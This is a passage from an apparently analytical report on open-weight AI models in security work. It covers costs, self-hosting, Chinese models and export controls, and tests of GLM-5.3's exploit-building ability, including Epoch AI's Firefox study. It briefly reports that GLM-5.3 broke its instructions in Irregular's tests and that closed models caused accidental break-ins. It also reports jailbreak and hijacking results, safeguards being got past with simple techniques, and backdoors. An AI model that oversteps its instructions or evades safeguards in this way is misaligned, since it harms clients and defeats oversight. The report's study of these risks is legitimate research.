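| One short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 2% |
| One run on The Last Ones | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 | 54% |
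| One run on The Last Ones | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 1% |

At these prices, a team with 1,000 tasks a month would save $9,050 each month by using GLM-5.2 instead of Opus 4.6, or $12,220 by using V4-Pro instead of Opus 4.5. The figures of $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $0.28 for V4-Pro come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show how much cheaper V4-Pro is than GLM-5.2.

The cost figures for short tasks cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so they leave out the cost of failed attempts. If Opus 4.6 always succeeded and a team reran GLM-5.2 after each failure, GLM-5.2 would be cheaper as long as it succeeded in more than 40% of its attempts. V4-Pro would need to succeed in only about 2% of its attempts to be cheaper than Opus 4.5.

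Newer open-weight models are not always so cheap. Willison reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens that Kimi K3.1 Pro reads and $10 per million that it writes. This is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, both closed models. Kimi also wrote 150 million tokens on the tests in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. Compared with a model that charged twice as much per token but wrote the median amount, Kimi's output would cost 86% as much, so most of the saving would disappear.

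Newer open-weight models get more done per dollar, though. Faisal puts the cost of a successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run on AISI's new networks at about $42. In July, AISI estimated that a GLM-5.2 run cost $46, and those runs got an average of a third of the way through a less secure network.

### What advertised prices leave out

These are prices for hosted services. A team that wants to keep its data in-house needs hardware.

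GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model with about 700 billion parameters (weights), according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed format that takes one byte per parameter, so the weights alone fill about 700 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them could hold the model and the data it is processing.

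Moonshot's models are larger. Forkast says Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would need two of these servers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need three servers at one byte per parameter.

If each chip rents for $3 an hour, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month if it runs all the time. If the team also needs half an engineer's time to install, update and secure it, and that half costs $6,000 a month, the total is about $23,500. At AISI's prices, the same money would pay for about 1,550 tasks with Opus 4.6 or 3,840 with hosted GLM-5.2. A bank that scans its code every night might run more tasks than that each month, but a hospital with two security staff probably would not.

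Self-hosting is much cheaper as a backup. The hospital could store the weights, rent the server only in an emergency and pay about $2,300 for a four-day investigation. It would have to practise starting the server beforehand, and the records would be on a cloud provider's hardware during the investigation.

Integrating an open-weight model can cost more than the model itself. Someone has to connect the model to the team's logs and code, limit what it can change, and build tools like those that made a large difference in Semgrep's test. A closed model needs this work too, but its developer or a security vendor may already have done part of it.

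Someone also has to check the answers, and when checking is expensive, a model's reliability matters more than its price. If a specialist paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes per answer, checking adds $10 to every attempt. An attempt then costs $25.17 with Opus 4.6 and $16.12 with GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2 has to succeed in 64% of its attempts to be cheaper, up from 40% without checking. For V4-Pro, the required success rate rises from 2% to 46%.

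Some models also need closer checking than others. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete multi-stage attacks but violated its instructions in separate tests. A penetration tester has little use for a correct answer if the model left the client's network to get it. Closed models have the same problem, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidental break-ins showed, so a team has to supervise both kinds.

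### Reasons other than price

Privacy is often the strongest argument for self-hosting. A company may have promised customers that their source code will never leave its network, or a law may require a hospital to keep certain records in the country. Their security teams then can't use an ordinary hosted model, however good or cheap it is.

Published weights don't change, so a team that spends a month testing how well a model sorts alerts can still rely on the results a year later. But the model also isn't updated with information about new kinds of attack, so the team has to supply that information or replace the model.

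A team can fine-tune an open-weight model on its own past incidents to teach it which strange-looking events are normal on the team's network. This takes good examples and someone who knows how to train a model, which many small teams lack.

The best closed models are better than open-weight models, especially at long and difficult jobs, and this is the most obvious reason to choose one. They may also be harder to manipulate with instructions that an attacker hides in a file or log, which is a particular danger in security work. CAISI found that no publicly known attack of this kind worked on GLM-5.2. Against attacks that CAISI designed for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models.

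Developers of closed models also provide support, and they may notice if someone uses a hospital's stolen account to write exploits. A hospital that runs its own model has to keep its own usage records and have someone read them.

Some developers combine open weights with restricted access. Z.ai initially limited GLM-5.3's most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA. OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar verified access, but once GLM-5.3's weights were public, Z.ai could enforce its limits only on its own service.

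### Small models built for defence

A team that needs a model for only one job can avoid much of the hardware cost. In July 2026 the network equipment company Cisco published Antares, a family of small models that find where a known type of flaw is likely to be in a codebase. The user supplies the code and a description of the flaw from a public catalogue. Antares searches for relevant patterns, opens files and tries another approach when one fails. It then produces a ranked list of suspect files for a person to inspect, but doesn't write patches.

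*Antares* (2026), a technical report by Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues at Cisco, describes how they trained the models on security reasoning and example searches. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and gets a reward for success, here for naming the right files. Cisco also built a benchmark of 500 such searches.

The one-billion-parameter version of Antares scored 0.209 on Cisco's benchmark, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5 scored 0.229 and an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters scored 0.186, according to gmagazine. Cisco's *Antares-350M* (2026) reports that the smallest version, with 350 million parameters, finished all 500 searches in about 11 minutes on one H100 chip. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, those searches cost about 55 cents in total.

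This is an impressive result for such small models, but all the scores are low. A team that relied on any of these models alone would miss many flaws and open many harmless files. Unlike GPT-5.5, Antares was trained for exactly the task that the benchmark measures. Vijay and colleagues also report that Antares struggles with large codebases and with flaws spread over several files. Cisco recommends using it alongside other scanners and expert review.

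Cisco planned to vet people before letting them download the models and worked with US government agencies on the release, according to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026). Vetting can slow the models' spread but can't stop it, because their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone with a copy pass it on.

Laws aimed at frontier models would probably not cover Antares because it took so little computing to train, but the AI LEAD Act could make Cisco liable for defects in it. Small models can also depend on releases by larger companies. Cisco's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning*, a more general security model for local use, builds on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. If liability led Meta to publish fewer small models as well as fewer large ones, Cisco would have fewer to adapt.

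### What do security teams run?

Download counts are a poor guide to which models security teams use. The figures for a popular model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b cover every kind of user and don't measure how much each one uses the model. One bank might download a model once and use it every day for a year, while another company's automated test downloads the same files every night.

Some of the evidence on closed models is specific to security work. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. The partners used the model heavily, but they were a selected group, many of them large organisations, so we can infer little from this about an ordinary hospital or town council. For open-weight models, Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in is well documented, but a company that hosts such models is hardly typical.

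A survey would have to ask what teams use each model for, because a team can use several. For example, a team might run Antares on every change to its code, send the suspicious files to Claude and keep GLM-5.2 ready for emergencies. That team would count as a user of open-weight models, but losing them would affect it much less than it would affect a team whose data must stay on its premises.

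## Do rules on Western developers move security work to Chinese models?

If an American or European rule stops a company from publishing weights, security teams that need an open-weight model can download a Chinese one, and so can criminals. Chinese open-weight models became far more popular between 2024 and 2026, but price and quality explain the rise better than Western safety rules do. Security teams also can't count on continued access, because in October 2026 China proposed export controls on its most capable models.

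### The substitution argument

Suppose hospitals use an American open-weight model for security work, and a new liability law leads its developer to keep the next version closed. Some hospitals will pay for the closed version, some will keep using the old weights, and the rest will download a Chinese model of similar ability. Attackers can download the Chinese model too, so the law does little to prevent attacks. A patient hurt in an attack would then have a claim against a Chinese company instead of an American one.

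The argument that these rules move security work to Chinese models holds only if the Chinese model is about as good as the one the American company withheld. In October 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were ahead of the best American open-weight models, so a team that cares only about ability has probably switched already. Teams whose contracts or policies forbid Chinese software, such as suppliers to the armed forces, have the most to lose, because they would have to use a closed model or an older American open-weight one.

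The law would achieve more if the withheld model would have been the best open-weight model in the world, because attackers and defenders would both have to wait for a Chinese developer to release one as capable.

### Whom can a court or regulator reach?

A US court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has enough ties to the place where the victim sues. Selling subscriptions to local customers would help establish those ties, but uploading model weights that anyone can download might not. To collect money from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States, a victim who won would need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments, but no treaty obliges them to.

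The victim could sue in China instead. Under an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court, the victim would have to show that the provider of the generative AI software was at fault, not just that the software caused harm (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as their systems become more autonomous. The fault requirement is close to American negligence law, so the victim would have the same trouble proving carelessness, but in a foreign court.

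Some American rules might not cover a Chinese developer even on paper. SB 53 and the ARCH Act apply only to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Developers short of chips have a strong reason to train efficiently, and one could publish a dangerous model without crossing the American threshold. The EU's lower threshold is more likely to cover the same model, but an EU fine is a serious threat only to a developer with European business to lose.

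The website that hosts the weights is often easier for US authorities to reach. Hugging Face is an American company, and a US court or regulator could order it to remove a model. But Alibaba runs a similar site in China, ModelScope, and people can also share copies directly. Removal from Hugging Face would therefore be a bigger obstacle for a hospital that follows its own purchasing rules than for a determined gang.

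Larger models make users more dependent on cloud providers. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about three eight-chip servers, which few hospitals or gangs own, so most users would have to rent them. A senior engineer at Z.ai (Zhipu) told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run China's most advanced models at a scale that would threaten the country's security. A law that made American cloud companies check who runs such models could therefore hinder some attackers. Others would rent servers abroad or use stolen accounts, and a model the size of GLM-5.3 fits on a single server.

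Courts can most easily reach the business that uses the model, so the AI LEAD Act makes deployers liable when the developer is out of reach. This would discourage businesses from switching to Chinese models. Suppose a free Chinese model would save a hospital $30,000 a year but might cause $20 million of harm that the hospital would have to pay for. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, the expected cost is $20,000 and the hospital still gains by switching. At 0.2%, the expected cost is $40,000 and the hospital is better off with a developer it can sue. Criminals don't make this calculation, so the clause would make defenders less likely to switch without changing which models attackers use.

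### How much open-weight use is Chinese?

American models dominated at first. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford HAI, reports that many Chinese labs initially built their models on top of Meta's. Z.ai's flagship model was still closed in 2024. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time that year.

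*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that by March 2026, Hugging Face users had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than from any other. In August, four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese, according to *Weekly Review 34/2026*, a newsletter from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies.

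The most dramatic figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, puts Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic at over 45% in the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 2% a year earlier. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing, reports that total traffic grew from about 5 trillion tokens a week to more than 20 trillion over roughly the same period.

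Together these figures imply that weekly use of Chinese models grew from less than 0.1 trillion tokens to about 9 trillion. Weekly use of all other models more than doubled, from about 4.9 trillion to 11 trillion, even as their share fell. Chinese developers mostly won new work and took little existing work from other developers.

However, OpenRouter's figures are a poor measure of open-weight use. They include closed Chinese models, such as the flagships of Xiaomi and MiniMax, and Xiaomi's was the most used model. They leave out everyone who runs a model on their own hardware or buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The service also attracts programmers who compare prices, whereas security teams have good reason not to send confidential code through an intermediary.

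None of these sources separates security work from other uses. Hugging Face's security team turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, during the July break-in, but one incident can't show how common this is.

### Did regulation, price or quality cause the rise?

The timing suggests that Western safety rules were not the main cause of the shift to Chinese models. Downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American ones in 2025, when few of these rules were in force. The EU's duties also apply to Chinese developers, and the drop in Western open releases seems to have had other causes.

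Price is a more convincing explanation. Luong finds that Chinese labs charge far less than foreign competitors for high-end products and that these lower prices sped up adoption. GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much as GPT-5.5 through its developer's hosted service, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Daily Driver* (2026). Wing points to programming, which grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's traffic at the start of 2025 to more than half by mid-2026. Chinese models are especially good value for programming, where an agent can use millions of tokens in a day, so a lower price per token saves a lot of money.

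Chinese models attracted users through their quality as well as their low prices. China AI Dispatch reports that GLM-5.2 scored between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on a widely used index, higher than any earlier open-weight model. But Xiaomi's model ranked only tenth on the same index when it was the most used model on OpenRouter, so programmers apparently wanted a model that was cheap and good enough, not necessarily the best.

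More permissive licences also helped. Licences for earlier Chinese models restricted commercial use, while most current flagships use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

US export controls, which are not liability rules, did contribute to the shift toward Chinese models. Since October 2022 they have restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips. The Decoder describes the Chinese focus on models that need less computing power as a direct response. Cheung and Wang add that publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for the chip shortage.

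Distrust of China gave Chinese developers another reason to publish their models' weights. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said in 2025 that the company had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". (An API lets a customer's software use a hosted model.) A hospital that won't send patient records to a server in Beijing might still run a Chinese model on its own machines.

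The American government may have moved more users to Chinese models in June 2026, when its order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day, so users who had just lost the best closed model could download a strong replacement. The OpenRouter figures can't show how many did, because they mostly predate the suspension.

The past is an imperfect guide to the effects of strict liability. When California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, the best open-weight models were American, and a company that lost access to them would have had to use worse ones. A similar law today would push users towards Chinese models that many of them already know.

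### The proposed American ban

The US government could stop security work from moving to Chinese models by banning them. It came closest in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Cheung and Wang note that officials and commentators discussed banning or labelling open-weight models by country of origin. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration also considered sanctions against Chinese labs that had allegedly stolen American research through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

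The administration decided against a ban, according to Mozilla's account that September. It could still reverse that decision or take narrower measures, such as sanctions on a single lab or rules for government suppliers.

Amodei opposed the ban, though he conceded that it would have protected Anthropic from competition. He asked for mandatory testing, tighter controls on chips, and action against large-scale distillation. The chip and distillation measures would slow the development of Chinese models. Hospitals could keep using existing ones, but defenders who depend on Chinese weights would wait longer for better ones.

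Tests by US government evaluators at CAISI partly support worries about the security of Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model, when given a common jailbreak, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for leading American models. Agents running the DeepSeek model were also on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task, which is the more dangerous of the two faults for a security team.

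GLM-5.2 resisted such instructions much better in CAISI's 2026 tests. A blanket ban on Chinese models would have treated the two alike. Tests like these can't rule out a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that a developer trains into a model to appear only in special circumstances. Running the model on an isolated server would stop it from sending data out, but a backdoor could still make it overlook a flaw.

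Defenders can tolerate fewer American open-weight releases as long as Chinese ones are available, so a ban on Chinese models would also make American liability laws more harmful to them. If the United States banned the Chinese models and strict liability discouraged the release of American ones, a law-abiding hospital that needs to run a model privately would have very few to choose from.

### Why US export controls leave published weights alone

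US export controls apply to technology that leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. They generally don't apply to material that anyone can obtain and share without restriction, because an export licence can't keep foreigners from getting something already public. They also offer no direct way to stop an American from downloading a Chinese model, because that is an import.

The Biden administration kept this exemption in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, but not to export published weights. Officials judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time, partly because the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect,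 and no replacement had appeared by August 2026, according to Cheung and Wang.

Open-weight models still trail closed ones, but they are now far more capable than anything available in January 2025. If officials repeated the assessment, they could reach a different conclusion about the risks and still face the same practical problem with public model files.

Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. This seems right for published weights but too broad for closed ones, since the June order showed that the government can cut foreigners off from an American company's hosted models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

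Advanced chips are the most obvious chokepoint, because a developer needs thousands of them to train the next model. The government could also step in before publication, by sending an American developer a letter like Anthropic's and demanding a licence before it uploads its weights. The developer could object that this restricts speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights are harder to defend on this ground, because people can't read a file of several hundred billion numbers the way they can read source code.

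The exemption could also discourage companies from vetting who downloads their weights. A company that lets only vetted people download them, as Cisco planned to do with Antares, may not have made them public in the legal sense. If the government later placed export controls on such models, that company might need a licence to give foreign users access, while a competitor that let everyone download its weights would not.

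### China's draft export catalogue

The Chinese government can block the publication of model weights more easily than the US government can, and it has started to create the legal means to do so. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* [Announcement No. 48]).

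The ministries put the technical limits in an annex. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that a large model would need a licence if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, had more than 2 trillion parameters or ranked in the global top ten for capability. The article relies on a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds the size limit, with 2.8 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3 has only about 700 billion, but it might still need a licence because of its capability ranking.

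The draft would require an export licence for models of any size trained on what China classifies as "important data". It would ban exports of models trained on "core data" and of agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

Two entries in the draft concern hacking directly: one would ban exports of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code, and the other would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. In an interview published by CCTV News (2026), *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, a ministry spokesperson said that attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure and that it could endanger national security if it reached criminals or other hostile groups.

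Whether the controls apply also depends on how a company offers a model. The spokesperson's answers imply the following treatment for a model above the limits:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No licence needed |
| Offers a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | No licence needed |
| Leaves up weights that it has already published | No licence needed |
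| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model in a foreign customer's data centre | Licence needed |

Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that earlier open releases fall outside the controls and that future ones can get automatic licences. The ministry says that companies with these licences could export almost as soon as they file the paperwork, and that it wants to encourage open-source AI.

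Companies already have to register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. This requirement began on 16 October and will last until the final catalogue takes effect. It covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and each company has to decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. Companies must state on the form who will receive the technology and in which country, which a developer releasing weights publicly can't easily do.

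The announcement describes this step as registration, not approval. But Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds more like permission. Neither company had confirmed the claim when Stan reported it on 25 October.

The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the licensing rules remain a proposal. The registration duty has not stopped large open releases. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

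### Could China cut off the supply?

The draft would do little immediate harm to Western defenders if officials apply it as the ministry describes. Developers would automatically get licences to release new weights, and nobody would have to delete old ones. But developers who can now publish freely would need a licence, which the government could later make harder to get without passing a new law.

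If Chinese open-weight models were no longer available, security teams would lose the more useful way to use Chinese models, which is running them on their own machines. They could still send requests to a Chinese company's servers, but they might have to share sensitive data with that company. Had Hugging Face done this in July, it would have sent Z.ai its stolen credentials.

The hacking entries are a more immediate concern. A general-purpose model that finds flaws and writes exploits could count as vulnerability-discovery technology, which needs a licence, or as malicious-code technology, which the draft would ban. Automatic licences presumably wouldn't exempt a model from the ban. The outcome depends on whether officials apply the entries only to specialised tools or to any model that can do this work. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*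 (2026) pointed out that anyone could download GLM-5.3 when the ministries made their proposal, which suggests that they were not yet treating such models as banned.

A cautious developer might weaken its model's hacking skills before publishing it, to avoid both entries. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, though perhaps for other reasons. If developers got better at removing these skills, Western defenders would still get Chinese weights, but the weights would become less useful to them.

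Some Chinese experts want stricter rules. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed that developers file paperwork for basic open models, undergo a security assessment for frontier ones and, in principle, not publish core national security technology. Huang Li, another scholar, would forbid developers to publish weights that people could use to find system vulnerabilities, which would rule out most of the models that interest a security team. Cheung and Wang report that the commerce ministry had also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by early July to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

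China also has reasons to favour open weights. They help Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to popular models, and they support China's offer to share AI with developing countries. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source" but also asked for security and controllability. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded in August that the government had not decided how to balance these aims. The October draft leans towards openness but gives officials a way to change course.

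Chinese companies might also close their best models without being ordered to. ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without publishing the weights. Cheung and Wang describe a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about revenue from hosted access. Meta faced the same choice with Muse Spark. The dispute suggests that the supply of Chinese weights could shrink for commercial reasons, as the Western supply did.

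## Have published weights helped attackers more than defenders?

There isn't enough evidence to say. The best test so far is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026. Its hacking ability is close to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Public evidence from the two months after GLM-5.3's release doesn't link it to any major attack. But Epoch AI used it to attack six Firefox releases in a row, and criminals who run a model privately leave few traces of its use.

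### How capable is GLM-5.3?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and put the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai admits that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came entirely from later stages of training.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 (figures reproduced in KIberblick). CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57%. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 was about three points lower than Z.ai's. On CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was behind both at exploiting flaws.

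Outside testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute judged GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Irregular's tests, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

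Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is included when someone downloads the weights. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards.

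Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. It launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

### What people predicted

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects predictions from April about what would happen if a model like Mythos spread. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said such a model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the fallout "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos because attackers would learn of previously unknown flaws in almost all software.

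These predictions are hard to check because none includes a level of damage that would confirm it. Chmura (2026) forecast in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months, which is easier to check.

Lambert took the opposite view a little over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He accepted that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but expected it to accelerate existing trends rather than cause a sudden jump in risk.

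GLM-5.3's release is an imperfect test of that claim, because defenders had almost five months to prepare for it. During that time, Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to look for software flaws, and software makers could fix some of them before attackers had a similar model. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers would have had it while those flaws were still unknown. A calm September may therefore mean that Mythos was less dangerous than people feared, or that holding it back worked.

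### Epoch AI's Firefox study

When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code can become public before users get the update. Anyone who reads the new code may be able to work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Security specialists call the delay between the code's release and the user's update the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use public security fixes to attack Firefox. The test covered the six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public at the time of release. It had to build a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

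The model succeeded against all six versions. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic offline test environment. A criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that preparation but could reuse it for later versions.

The attacks on the most recent versions needed an additional, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, so research with an open-weight model also made the browser safer.

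None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 for the study, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. So users don't always have to run an open-weight model privately to avoid its safeguards.

GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on that attempt as well. Ament and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a possible candidate, and Moonshot has since published its weights.

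The study measured whether GLM-5.3 could build an attack, not how much harm criminals would do with it. A real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page before their browsers updated, avoid security software and make money from the stolen files. The study also didn't compare GLM-5.3 with a closed model or measure how much it could help Mozilla. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

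Anthropic had already studied the same problem with its own closed models in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. It chose Firefox, which updates automatically, as close to a best case for defenders. The median delay between a fix and its release was still 19 days for the patches studied, and businesses typically take many weeks or months to fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI's new finding was that an attacker could develop N-day exploits cheaply without special access to a closed model.

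Mozilla and Google now release browser updates every week. If a fix became public just after a release, an attacker who needed two days to turn it into an exploit would have five days to use it before the next release. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This would help against attackers with any kind of model, but it is difficult for open-source projects, which normally develop their code in public.

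### The October 2026 surge in software flaws

In October 2026 software makers disclosed so many serious flaws that some people called the month "Black October". The year's total had already been rising quickly. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 published flaws in the first eight months of 2026. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported on 18 November that the total had passed 100,000. If the two counts are comparable, the monthly rate more than doubled after August, from about 7,200 to about 16,000.

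A published flaw is not the same as a successful attack. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, gives most of the figures in this table, which come from Cisco's Talos unit:

| Stage | What is known | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Published flaws rose 105% in a year | More organisations can now register flaws |
| Flaws fixed | Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, against about 100 a month before June | A fix protects only people who install it |
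| Flaws exploited | Additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year | Investigators may confirm attacks late or never |
| Damage done | No reliable total exists | Victims may not know or disclose how attackers got in |

The 37% rise fits Chmura's forecast, although other causes could explain it. Attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October update and three of the 975 in September's. The number of exploited flaws will probably grow for both months, because attackers can still use a flaw after Microsoft has published the fix. Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code.

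Attackers act quickly on the flaws they choose to exploit. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In September, attackers began exploiting a flaw in GitLab, a widely used system for managing code, one day after it became public (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*).

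Installing a fix can also be harder than it sounds. In October, GitLab fixed another critical flaw, this one 12 years old, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). The makers of Alpine Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, rebuilt their GitLab server after someone tried to exploit the flaw. They then found that upgrading GitLab alone had left an underlying flaw in place, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

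AI has also made the number of published exploits less informative. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. Fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws, and when the researchers reject an entry, it is usually because it contains no exploit code.

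### Did open-weight or closed models cause the surge?

Closed models probably found most of the new flaws. The most prominent case in October was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, reports that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found them independently with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both closed models. Calif was working in an OpenAI programme to improve open-source software.

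The timing also suggests that GLM-5.3 did not start the surge. Microsoft's monthly totals began to rise in June, more than two months before Z.ai published the model. But Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, so the dates alone can't rule out that open-weight models contributed.

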